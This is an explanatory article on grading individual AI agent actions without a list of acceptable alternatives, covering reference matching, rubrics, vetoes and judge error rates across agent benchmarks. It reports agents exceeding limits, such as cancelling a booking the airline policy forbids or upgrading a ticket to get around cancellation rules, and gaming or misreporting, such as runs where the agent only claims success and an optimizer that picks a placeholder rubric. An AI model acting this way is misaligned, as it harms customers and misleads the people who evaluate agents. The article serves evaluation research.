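# Grading a single agent action when no one has listed the acceptable alternatives

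## The problem: one action, many possible alternatives, no list

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking a series of actions and reading the result of each. A customer-service agent looks up a booking or writes to the customer; a coding agent opens a file or runs a shell command. People who build, buy or train agents want to know whether the individual actions were acceptable, so a person or a program has to grade them. But in most situations several actions would have been acceptable, and nobody has listed them.

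The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. An action in this test is either a message or a tool call, which is a request to run one named function. Each action produces an observation, such as a database record, an error or the customer's reply. The state is the contents of the databases and everything the agent and the customer have done so far. A run is the whole sequence from the start of the task to its end (many papers call it a trajectory), and the prefix of an action is the part of the run before it. The airline agent has six tools that only read records and six that write, meaning they change a record.

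### A cancelled booking

This case is adapted from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a study of forbidden writes on this benchmark. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The airline's policy does not allow it, but the agent calls `cancel_reservation` anyway, and the booking is gone.

The policy printed in *τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark's predecessor, illustrates the kind of rules involved. Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business tickets can still be cancelled, but economy tickets can be cancelled only if the customer bought travel insurance and its condition is met. The cancellation tool doesn't check any of these rules, so the agent has to. Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket three days ago, has no insurance, and wants to cancel only because her plans changed.

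The agent could instead have looked up the fare rules or the booking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports that choice, since its scenarios for this domain include customers whose stated reason does not qualify but whose reservation may still qualify because of its cabin or booking time. The agent could also have asked the customer a question, refused and explained why, offered to move her to another flight, or called in a human colleague. Two experienced supervisors might disagree about which of these five actions is preferable, but all are defensible, and there are others.

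Whether each of these actions is good or bad depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Looking up the booking makes sense before the agent has read it, but very little sense the fourth time. Cancelling would have been correct if the customer had bought her ticket that morning. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) pairs test cases that end in the same action, which complies with company policy in one state and violates it in the other. A grader who sees the action without the state cannot tell the two cases apart. The curators kept a pair only if the reconstructed state revealed the violation and no single action did.

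### The acceptable set and the two errors

The acceptable set *A(s)* contains every action that would have been acceptable in state *s*. Grading an action *a* means deciding whether it belongs to *A(s)*. In the airline case, one can name five plausible members, but nobody could finish the list because a message can take any wording.

The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or a model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained for the job. It receives evidence and returns a verdict of accept or reject. The evidence may omit part of the state, as when a judge is given the conversation but not the fare rules. It may also include information the agent could not have had, such as how the run ended. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking judges of agents, the judge gets the information the agent had at that step and nothing from later in the run.

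A grader can go wrong in two ways. It can pass an unacceptable action, which is a false accept, or fail an acceptable one, which is a false reject. The corresponding rates are conditional probabilities:

- false-accept rate = P(grader accepts *a* | *a* is not in *A(s)*)
- false-reject rate = P(grader rejects *a* | *a* is in *A(s)*)

Both rates measure how often the grader errs on actions already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Neither gives the chance that an accepted action is acceptable, because that also depends on how common bad actions are. Suppose a grader has a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 5%. If 100 of 1,000 actions are unacceptable, it passes 30 bad ones and 855 good ones, so about 3% of what it passes is bad. If 500 are unacceptable, 24% of what the same grader passes is bad.

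Leniency, a grader's tendency to make more false accepts than false rejects, is common. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 runs in which agents operated computers and phones, and compared their verdicts with human ones. The judges graded whole runs, but the arithmetic is the same for single actions. Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, accepted 99.8% of the successful runs and more than half of the failed ones.

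Leniency is a matter of where the grader draws the line, and a grader can draw it badly while still telling good from bad quite well. Picture a grader that gives every action a score and accepts those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false accepts and fewer false rejects, and the ranking of the actions stays as it was. Two judges tested by Sun and colleagues come close to this picture:

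| Judge | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.0% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.8% | 17.5% | 15.2% |

The two graders err equally often on average, but one leans towards passing actions and the other towards failing them. A user who cares mostly about missed failures would pick the one that leans towards failing.

The line can also shift for reasons unrelated to what is being graded. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment on video question answering that varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. With an equally strong skew towards rejection, the rate roughly matched the human consensus.

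A different fault is that a grader can't tell good cases from bad ones, and moving the threshold doesn't fix that. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five model judges could separate real successes on τ²-bench from runs in which the agent had only claimed success. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Making such a judge stricter would catch more of the false claims mainly by failing more of the real successes.

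Papers in this literature use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses, because "positive" means whatever the grader is meant to detect. A safety classifier is meant to detect danger, so a dangerous action that it misses is a false negative, whereas a success judge is meant to detect success, so a failed run that it passes is a false positive. Both errors are false accepts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on defects in a deployed transaction agent, counts the defects its judge missed as false negatives. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, use "false positives" for bad steps that a judge marked as good, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* does the same. Im avoids the problem by using "false pass" and "false fail". A low "false-negative rate" can therefore mean that a grader rarely misses danger or that it rarely fails good work, depending on the paper's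 definition.

### Four questions that graders confuse

The question "Was that a good action?" can mean at least four things: whether the action was the best available, whether it was good enough, whether it advanced the task, or whether it was permitted.

In the airline case, the answers differ. The cancellation completed the task as the customer saw it, but it was not permitted. Refusing was permitted and good enough, although it gave the customer nothing she had asked for. Offering another flight may have been the best action, but a grader would have to compare it with everything else the agent could have done to establish that. To belong to *A(s)*, an action only has to be permitted and be one that a competent person in the agent's position could defend.

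Published labels often mix these questions. In the dataset of Fan and colleagues, each of the 8,509 steps has one label that covers both progress and permission. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes breaking policy. The forbidden cancellation would get −1 for the policy breach, the same label as a misread search result. The annotators used 0 to avoid penalizing necessary exploration, so counting it as a failure creates false rejects. It was also the hardest label for model judges. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the value of a neutral step can depend on whether other actions would have sufficed. A grader without a list of acceptable alternatives lacks that information.

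*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a judge to identify which subgoal each step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. These labels help locate where an agent got stuck, but they do not establish that the agent was allowed to do what it did.

Actions that advance the task but break a rule are not rare. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, in airline runs that ended in the correct result, an ordinary agent with no added safeguard skipped a look-up required by the policy before 25.4% of its write actions. Some breaches are slight. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, but did so without the calculator tool its instructions required. Whether a grader should fail that step depends on which of the four questions it is answering.

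It can also be unclear whether an action is permitted. In a run described in *Soteria* (2026), an airline agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it cancellable, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full marks, but *Soteria* classes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the same policy and took a different view of a closely related manoeuvre, upgrading a basic economy ticket to change the flight. The policy allows each step but does not address combining them, so Cao considers both trying the manoeuvre and refusing it defensible. The benchmark's maintainers later revised two tasks that depend on this point, allowing the manoeuvre in one and requiring the agent to refuse it in the other.

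### Evidence for and evidence against

Without a list of acceptable actions, a grader usually starts from two kinds of firm information that affect the verdict differently: a reference action, which somebody recorded in advance as correct for the state, and a set of rules.

A match with the reference is usually good evidence that the action is acceptable, but not proof, because the reference may be wrong. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for agents includes the original τ-bench airline test, and the *Benchmark* page for that test warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. The *Benchmark* page for the cleaned-up version says the faults include answer keys with flight cancellations that policy forbids. The agent in the example would pass if graded against such a key.

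A mismatch is even weaker evidence, because the reference is only one of an unknown number of acceptable actions. Cao found seven airline tasks in τ²-bench where the policy supported more than one reading and the key recorded only one. In one of them, the policy lets an agent compensate a customer for a delayed flight after "changing or cancelling the reservation". The agents took this to mean that a change or cancellation had to come first, so they withheld the payment, but the correct action in the key was to pay. Three models made four attempts each, and all twelve attempts failed. Whether a reading is defensible is a matter of judgement, here largely one auditor's, but the maintainers independently revised all seven tasks. Cao separates such loopholes, where the key is one valid reading among several, from annotation conflicts, where the key contradicts the policy on any reading. A conflict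 requires a new key, while a loophole can be fixed by clarifying the policy or accepting several answers.

A grader can conclude more from a broken rule. If the policy plainly forbids the cancellation and the booking record shows that no exception applies, the action lies outside *A(s)*, and the grader can reject it without knowing any acceptable alternative. This conclusion depends on the rule and the facts being right, as the upgrade cases show. But an action that breaks no rule can still be unacceptable because it is useless. The agent in the *Soteria* example, for instance, also fetched the same reservation twice.

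If the reference and the rules are both sound, they enclose the acceptable set from two sides:

{reference action} ⊆ *A(s)* ⊆ {actions that no rule forbids}

The inner set usually has one member, while the outer set may have thousands. In the airline case, where refusal is the reference, the look-up, the question, the offer of another flight and the call to a colleague all fall between the two sets, so the grader has to use judgement on them.

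### Four ways of grading

Reference-based grading compares the agent's action with one recorded in advance. One form, in τ²-bench, checks whether every tool call in a stored solution also occurs in the run.

Rubric-based grading replaces the list of acceptable actions with written criteria that any acceptable action should meet. In *ARCO* (2026), a model uses the context available at each step to write criteria for that step, such as whether a search was well aimed or repeated an earlier one.

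Outcome-based grading infers an action's quality from what happened afterwards. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prompts a model to look at what followed each action and score the action from −3 (clearly harmful or useless) to +3 (clearly useful).

Counterfactual grading compares the action's outcome with what other actions would have led to in the same state. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) applies this idea to interventions on an agent by measuring what intervening at each step of a run would have achieved.

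## Comparing the action with a reference

The simplest way to grade an agent's action is to check whether it matches what a person did in the same situation. Mind2Web (Deng and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-used example. Annotators carried out tasks on real websites, and the dataset stores a snapshot of each page with the annotator's action. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) still grade agents on 1,009 of its runs in *Critic Experience Bank*. A step passes if the agent picks a page element that the dataset marks as correct and performs the recorded operation on it, such as clicking or typing.

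### From a demonstration to a verdict

A person first completes the task while a program records every screen and action. The grader then goes through the recording one step at a time. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), the agent sees a reconstructed history of the task up to that step and proposes the next action. The grader parses the proposal into an action type, such as clicking, scrolling or typing, and its parameters, such as coordinates or text.

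Parsing can be difficult because the agent and the recording may use different sets of actions. For example, some recordings contain an "open app" action that some agents lack. The phone study therefore scores only steps where the agent's action exists in both sets, and reports only tasks in which at least 95% of the steps meet that condition.

If the type differs from the recorded one, the action fails. If the types agree, the grader compares the parameters and allows some slack. *MAGA* (2026), which trains a single agent for phones, desktops and websites, uses rules like these:

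| Action | Accepted if |
|---|---|
| Click, long press, hover, double click | the point lies within 0.07 of the shorter screen side from the reference point |
| Drag | both ends lie within 0.14 of the shorter screen side from their references |
| Typed text, app name, web address | the text is identical, or its token F1 is above 0.5 |
| Keyboard shortcut | the keys are identical |
| Action without parameters | the type matches |

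On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, 0.07 of the shorter side is about 76 pixels. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, allows 50 pixels, and one of the measures in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) allows 14% of the screen width, or 151 pixels. A click 100 pixels off target would pass under the widest of these rules and fail under the other two. None of these distances depends on what else is on the screen, so a click within 76 pixels of the target can land on a neighbouring button. The stricter measure of step success in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* therefore requires the click to land inside the target's bounding box, the rectangle around the button.

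Token F1 measures how much two texts overlap. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the agent's text. If the reference is "best pizza in Naples" and the agent types "pizza Naples", the F1 is 0.67 and the step passes, as it should. But if the reference is "flights to Paris on 3 May" and the agent types "flights to Paris on 4 May", the grader passes a search for the wrong day, because five of the six words match and the F1 is 0.83.

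Tolerances allow for imprecision, but they don't help when an agent takes a different acceptable action. *SecAgent* (2026), a study of agents for Chinese phone apps, gives two common cases. A user can submit a search by tapping the search button or by choosing a suggestion, and can reach a page by tapping its tag or by swiping sideways. A swipe and a tap are different types of action, so if the reference is a tap, the rules above would mark the swipe wrong regardless of where it leads.

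In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a score based on one recorded action "partially verifiable", because an action that doesn't match the recording may still be acceptable. A match shows that an action is acceptable only if the recording is right. In AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, Yang and colleagues report errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates, which they corrected before using the data.

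### How often a faultless agent fails

Suppose *A(s)* contains *K* actions, the reference lists *r* of them, and an agent that never errs is equally likely to choose any of the *K*. The agent matches the reference with probability *r/K*, so the grader's false-reject rate for this agent is 1 − *r/K*. If *r/K* is the same at every step and the choices are independent, the agent matches at every step of an *n*-step run with probability (*r/K*)ⁿ. With half of the acceptable actions listed, that probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, for a five-step run, so a grader that requires a match at every step would fail about 97% of these faultless runs. Even with 90% of the acceptable actions listed, it would fail about 41%.

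For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had annotators list the acceptable actions on 4,173 phone screens, and they found an average of 2.95 per screen. They conclude that a single reference could wrongly fail an agent on up to 66% of steps, which is 1 − 1/2.95. The rate would be lower for an agent that chooses evenly among the acceptable actions, because some screens offer many alternatives and others none. If half the screens had one acceptable action and the other half had 4.9, the average would still be 2.95, but the reference would wrongly fail this agent on 40% of steps.

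Real agents don't choose evenly, either. An agent trained on demonstrations tends to do what the demonstrators did, so it matches more often than *r/K*. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured. Im and colleagues tested m3a, a simple phone agent powered by GPT-4.1, on tasks from AndroidWorld, a live test. Three human judges who read its full runs put its success rate at 32.27%. On recorded screens from the same tasks, matching against a single path gave 16.18%, and matching against all the listed actions gave 33.97%.

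Strict matching also narrowed the gap between good and mediocre agents. When several acceptable actions were listed per step, the best GPT-4.1 set-up completed 42.72% of the tasks and the best set-up of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini completed 32.68%, a gap of about ten percentage points. With only one action listed per step, the same two set-ups scored 27.36% and 23.03%, a gap of about four points.

### Looser forms of matching

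The obvious fix is to list more acceptable actions. *OpenCUA* (2025) includes a test of 100 computer tasks with several hand-picked valid options at each step. For *SecAgent*, annotators rechecked 2,574 steps and added the alternatives they found. Im and colleagues had two language models propose candidates. Annotators added more and removed some, and three people voted on each step. These methods raise *r* but don't determine *K*, because the list includes only what the models and annotators thought of, and a majority vote can remove an unusual but acceptable action.

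*ElderBench* collects several demonstrations of the same task and merges the screens they share, producing a graph whose nodes are screens and whose links are the recorded actions. An agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final node and it then declares the task finished. It can switch between demonstrators' routes partway through, but a route outside the graph still counts as a failure.

For agents that call tools, LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four ways to compare a run with a reference:

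- **Strict:** the same calls in the same order.
- **Unordered:** the same calls in any order.
- **Superset:** at least the calls in the reference, with extra calls allowed.
- **Subset:** no calls beyond those in the reference.

Suppose the airline agent's reference run reads the customer's record, reads the booking and then cancels it. An agent that reads the two records in the opposite order fails strict matching and passes unordered matching, which seems right. But an agent that cancels first and reads the records afterwards also passes unordered matching. Superset matching permits any extra call, whether a harmless look-up or the cancellation of a second booking that the customer wanted to keep. The τ²-bench check that looks for every call in a stored solution is a form of superset matching, and it does not grade actions outside that solution. Subset matching would catch the second cancellation,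 but it would also pass an agent that made no calls.

A grader can also compare an action's effect instead of its form, since two shell commands may look different and leave the same files behind. To grade one step, the grader runs the agent's action and the reference action from the same state and checks whether the resulting states are equal. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar comparison for whole runs in τ-bench, which checks the final database against a stored correct one. Comparing states accepts every equivalent form of a write action, but it is little use for read actions, because neither a necessary look-up nor a pointless one changes the database.

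Zeng and colleagues use a similar method on 200 shell tasks from the InterCode-Bash benchmark. A step passes if it raises the environment's score by more than 0.05, with a separate rule for final steps. A command that only searches for the right file may fail this test even though the task depends on it. They had the same problem on Mind2Web-Live, where each task has a few checkpoints, such as a page the agent must reach. Passing only the steps that reached a checkpoint gave a pass rate of 13.7%, because all the preparatory steps failed. They instead passed every step up to the last checkpoint reached, which raised the rate to between 26% and 30% but also passed any useless steps before that checkpoint.

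### After the agent leaves the recorded path

A recording contains references only for the states that the demonstrator visited. If the demonstrator tapped the search button and the agent opens a menu, the agent's next screen may not appear in the recording. In that case, the agent's next action has no reference. The next recorded action was taken on a different screen and may not be possible on this one.

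Many tests avoid the problem by returning the agent to the recorded path. In MobiBench, an agent that picks any listed action moves to the next recorded screen, and its history shows the default action instead of its own. Every action is then graded on a screen that has a reference, but the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its choices. On screens with more than 40 elements, this method put the success rate at 47.91%, while human judges put it at 17.36%. Im and colleagues explain that the recorded path is often the shortest one, so an agent that starts on a longer route is moved onto a shorter one. This error is not visible in their headline figure of 94.72% agreement with human judges, because that figure corresponds to the relative difference between the two overall success rates, 33.97% and 32.27%, and the method underestimated success on simpler screens.

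Yang and colleagues work out what matching on recorded states can reveal about success in live use. Their bound is

P(success) ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*)

Here *H* is the maximum number of steps, *M* is the agent's average match rate, and *η* is the probability that the agent takes an acceptable action other than the recorded one. *C* measures how much more often some state occurs in the agent's runs than in the recordings; it equals 1 if every state occurs equally often in both. The bound assumes that every failed run contains at least one unacceptable action and that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings.

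For the faultless agent from before, with five steps, half of the acceptable actions listed and *C* = 1, *M* and *η* are both 0.5, so the bracket is zero and success is certain. Somebody who sees only the match rate and sets *η* to zero gets a bound of 1 − 2.5, which is negative and therefore uninformative. In practice *η* is unknown, for the same reason that *K* is.

The match rate can still rank similar agents if *C* and *η* are roughly the same across them. Yang and colleagues checked this on successive versions of their own models, comparing match rates on AndroidControl with success on AndroidWorld. The correlation was 0.89 when training kept the models close to their starting point, and 0.63 when it did not.

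A better solution, where available, is to compute a new reference for each state the agent reaches. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. Jev is a commercial model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text. They tested Jev in five text-based games where a program can supply a reference action in every state, including those Jev reaches after a mistake.

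| Game | Source of the reference | Steps that agree | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Hand-written expert program | 17.9% | 35.1% |
| BabyAI-Text (moving around a grid) | Bot | 8.6% | 20.8% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | Solver | 35.2% | 42.2% |
| Blackjack | Exact optimum | 90.0% | 42.6% (hands won) |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | Exact optimum | 29.9% | 13.4% |

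Every action now gets a verdict, but it is compared with only one reference action when several may be equally good. Deußer and colleagues therefore call agreement a lower bound on step quality. For instance, the ALFWorld program searches rooms in a fixed order, so an agent that looks in the fridge before the cupboard can disagree with it without doing anything wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, agreed with the program on only 22.2% of its steps but still completed 54.5% of the games. The bound also depends on the quality of the reference, and the ALFWorld program completes only 90.3% of the games.

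In BabyAI-Text and TextWorld, the programs that produce the reference actions have access to information the agent lacks, such as the location of objects it has not yet seen. The reference may therefore be a step straight toward an object that a sensible agent would still be searching for. The grader then fails the agent for lacking information it could not have had.

However, low agreement can reflect real failure rather than references that are too narrow. In BabyAI-Text, 74% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two steps and got the same result, so failure explains much of the disagreement there. Recomputing references also requires a program that can solve the task from any state, which exists for many games but not for most customer complaints.

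### Strict rules against a permissive judge

To estimate how many mismatches are acceptable actions, Zeng and colleagues graded the same steps twice, once by rule and once with a model judge. They used Mind2Web and AMEX, a collection of recorded phone tasks in which a tap passes if it lands inside the area that the human demonstrator touched. They gave the judge, GPT-5.4, each agent action alongside the recorded one and the agent's stated reasoning. Its permissive instructions were to pass a step that served the same purpose as the reference, explored harmlessly or made some progress. It was to fail a step that used a clearly wrong control, did something destructive that the reference did not, or repeated a recent step to no effect.

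Across three agents, the judge agreed with the rules on 74% to 82% of steps. Most disagreements were steps that the rules failed and the judge passed. These made up 13% to 22% of all steps, while the reverse happened on at most 7%. When GPT-5.4 was both the agent and the judge, the share of steps that passed rose from 19% under the rules to 32% under the judge on Mind2Web, and from 69% to 88% on AMEX.

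When an action fails under the reference rule but passes under the judge, either the reference was too narrow or the judge was too lenient. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, 18.9% of all steps changed from fail to pass in this way. The data don't separate acceptable actions that the rule wrongly failed from bad actions that the judge wrongly passed, so this figure doesn't show how often either error occurs. Zeng and colleagues note that agreement does not establish which labels are closer to the truth. To find out, people would have to grade the disputed steps and a sample of the undisputed ones, since the rule and the judge can both be wrong about the same step.

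The changes from pass to fail are fewer but harder to explain. On Mind2Web, the judge failed about a third of the steps that had matched the reference, although an action that matches the reference should normally serve the same purpose. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. Others may be real errors that the rule missed, because it checks the page element and the type of operation but not the text the agent typed.

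### Expert verdicts on whole runs

Expert labels exist for whole runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks and had six specialists in web agents label them. They compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and of the benchmarks' own rule-based evaluators.

When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules rejected 44.1% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that names the park in a full sentence. The model judges passed more of the successful runs, but at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

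The rules under-reported some agents' success more than others'. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, while the rules put them at 25.6% and 29.5%. A team choosing between the two models by the official score would have picked the one that the experts considered worse.

These evaluators mostly check a final answer or page, so the 44.1% is not a false-reject rate for single actions. An agent can take an unusual route and still pass, and one badly worded answer can fail a run in which every earlier step was sound. Still, the figure shows that a narrow definition of the correct answer can cause many false rejections, even when the agent is free to take any route.

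### Where matching is the right method

Matching is appropriate when the agent must take particular steps. LangChain recommends strict order when, for example, an agent must look up a policy before it authorizes an action. A comparison of end states cannot detect a skipped look-up, because a look-up doesn't change the database. It would pass all the airline runs in *PolicyGuide* that reached the correct result without the required look-ups. A grader that checks the order of calls would catch these runs, and it needs to match only the calls that the policy prescribes.

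Matching also works when only one action is acceptable. With *K* = 1 and a correct reference, 1 − *r/K* is zero, and a mismatch is as conclusive as a match. The number of acceptable actions depends on the state as well as the task. A booking number field has one correct entry, but the screen before it may have offered several ways to reach the form. Im and colleagues found that screens with more elements tend to allow more acceptable actions, so a single reference is safest on screens with few elements. A test can use strict matching on steps where annotators looked for alternatives and found none. On other steps, it can treat a mismatch as undecided until another kind of grader has checked the action.

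## Scoring the action against written criteria

The five defensible replies to the airline customer share no tool call or wording, but all of them are relevant to her request and none cancels the ticket. A rubric lists properties like these, so a grader can apply it to an action that nobody foresaw.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on which actions the rubric accepts. It includes 300 cases in which a tool returns an error and the agent has a replacement with the same function. GPT-4o called that replacement in 42.3% of cases, which would be its score if no other action were accepted. The rubric also accepts any other available tool that could reasonably help with the task. GPT-4o chose one in another 46.3% of cases, which raises its score to 88.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two scores are 78.0% and 96.3%, so the gap between the models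 shrinks from 36 points to 8. The second set of scores depends on a model judge's decisions about whether each alternative was reasonable.

### Prohibitions, preconditions and qualities

A criterion can be a prohibition, a precondition or a graded quality. Prohibitions rule out actions such as cancelling a ticket when the policy doesn't allow it. Preconditions are things the agent must know or confirm before acting. For example, it must read a booking before changing it. Graded qualities, such as relevance and efficiency, come in degrees, so an action can be somewhat inefficient and still acceptable. Separate criteria also let a grader judge whether an action makes progress separately from whether it is permitted, which the single three-way label of Fan and colleagues does not.

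Code can check a criterion if the run records the relevant facts in a fixed form. For example, it can compare the booking time with the clock, or confirm that a look-up came before a write action. Other criteria, such as whether an explanation is clear, need a judge. The type of criterion doesn't determine which method to use. Code can catch some inefficiency, such as an identical repeated call, without a judge. Somebody has to decide whether "I suppose so" counts as consent, even though that criterion has a yes-or-no answer.

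Code checks are consistent, but they can test the wrong property. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a rule for grading agents that quote problematic passages from contracts. The rule required that at least half of the distinct words in the agent's and a human reviewer's quotations appear in both. Agents that skipped boilerplate with an ellipsis failed, although human readers considered their quotations correct.

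Code checks can also cover too little. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 simulated customer-support conversations. Its code checked whether the agent called every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B, a small open model, passed these checks in 86.8% of conversations. Five model judges, which also assessed whether the agent had followed the workflow and solved the problem, passed it in only 10.8% on average.

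### A rubric for the cancelled booking

Suppose the agent has read the booking, which shows an uninsured economy ticket bought three days ago, and the customer has confirmed that she wants to cancel. The rubric below scores three possible next actions. A 1 means the action meets the criterion, a 0 means it doesn't, and a dash means the criterion doesn't apply.

| Criterion | Type | Checked by | Cancel | Refuse and explain | Read the booking again |
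|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not cancel unless the policy allows it | Prohibition | Code, except for the insurance condition | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the customer nothing that the records contradict | Prohibition | Judge | – | 1 | – |
| Has read the booking before changing it | Precondition | Code | 1 | – | – |
| Has the customer's agreement before changing it | Precondition | Judge | 1 | – | – |
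| Bears on the customer's request | Quality | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds something new to the run | Quality | Code for exact repeats, otherwise a judge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average of the criteria that apply** | | | **0.80** | **1.00** | **0.67** |

The refusal scores highest, as it should, but the forbidden cancellation scores higher than a harmless look-up. This is partly because cancelling is a write action, so it earns credit for two preconditions that don't apply to the look-up. If the grader counted all inapplicable criteria as met, the cancellation and the look-up would tie at 0.83.

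### Averages and vetoes

The problem remains if some criteria count for more than others. Let criterion *j* have weight *wⱼ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the grader accept any action whose weighted average score is at least *θ*. An action that breaks prohibition *k* and is otherwise perfect scores 1 − *wₖ*, so it passes unless *wₖ* is greater than 1 − *θ*. With a pass mark of 0.7, such an action fails only if the prohibition it breaks has a weight above 0.3. At most three prohibitions can have weights that high, and if three do, less than 0.1 is left for all the other criteria.

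A veto avoids this. The grader accepts an action only if it breaks no prohibition, meets every applicable precondition, and averages at least *θ* on the graded qualities alone. The cancellation now fails regardless of its other merits. The repeated look-up breaks no rule and averages 0.5 on the two qualities, so it passes only if *θ* is at most 0.5. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether a useless but harmless action is acceptable.

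A veto lets one mistaken flag fail a good action. If a judge wrongly flags acceptable actions 5% of the time on each of six criteria, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of the acceptable actions. A veto therefore suits criteria that the grader can check reliably and that matter enough to decide the grade on their own. In one of Wahi's examples, the judge failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term with automatic renewal, because the agent had not flagged a stray semicolon.

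Laskar and colleagues combine vetoes with minimum scores. A conversation passes only if it ends acceptably, the agent invents no action, the code checks find no serious failure, and the judge gives at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for complying with the rules. The judge also scores tool use, communication and efficiency, but those scores don't affect the verdict.

The grader also needs a rule for missing scores. In a prototype that Wahi describes, a program repeatedly rewrote a judge's rubric and kept the version whose ratings of code were closest to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the placeholder.

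### The step rubric of the Agent Planning Benchmark

The planning benchmark has a detailed rubric for single steps. The judge sees the task, the prefix, the available tools, a reference next step and the step that the agent proposes. Nobody executes the proposed step. The judge first decides whether to raise any of six error flags:

- **E1, goal:** the step departs from what the user asked for.
- **E2, premature conclusion:** the agent finishes or reports a result while necessary steps are missing.
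- **E3, constraint:** the step breaks an explicit instruction.
- **E4, logic:** the step needs information the agent doesn't have, or ignores information it does have.
- **E5, tool use:** the agent misuses a tool or gives it wrong parameters.
- **E6, hallucination:** the step refers to a tool or data that doesn't exist.

The constraint flag covers prohibitions, and the logic flag covers many preconditions. Code could check part of E6 by comparing the tool's name with the list, but the benchmark leaves this to the judge as well. The judge also gives the step one of six scores:

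| Score | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | No flags |
| 0.8 | One trivial tool-use error |
| 0.6 | One minor logic or tool-use error |
| 0.4 | Several such errors, or a premature conclusion |
| 0.2 | A wrong goal, a broken constraint or a hallucination |
| 0.0 | Several major errors, or a complete breakdown of logic |

The score depends on the worst errors, not an average of merits. The forbidden cancellation would get the constraint flag and a score of 0.2, even if everything else were right. A separate verdict of correct or incorrect is stricter, since any flag makes the step incorrect.

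The choice between score and verdict affects how far apart two agents appear. When models wrote a whole plan in advance and the judge graded it with a similar rubric, GPT-4o's plans averaged 0.62 and GPT-5's averaged 0.91. But 19.5% of GPT-4o's plans were fully correct, compared with 74.5% of GPT-5's. On single steps and short sequences of up to three steps, GPT-4o averaged 0.73, with 57.6% correct.

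According to the rubric, a step doesn't have to be "optimal" or "most efficient", and the reference is only one possible solution. But the judge must also be a harsh critic and treat any potential error or ambiguity as an error. The example for a score of 0.8 is an agent that uses "slightly different but equally valid search terms". A score of 0.8 requires a flag, so this step counts as incorrect, even though, according to the same page, the judge should not penalize valid approaches that differ from the reference.

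Questions to the user raise a similar problem. In the instructions' example of a premature conclusion, the reference step generates a report, but the agent asks whether the user wants to export it. The criticism may be fair if the user has already asked for the report. But a judge that follows the example closely could also fail an agent for checking a detail that is assumed in the reference. Repeated look-ups are ambiguous too, because the logic flag covers ignoring information the agent already has, while another instruction tells the judge not to penalize inefficiency.

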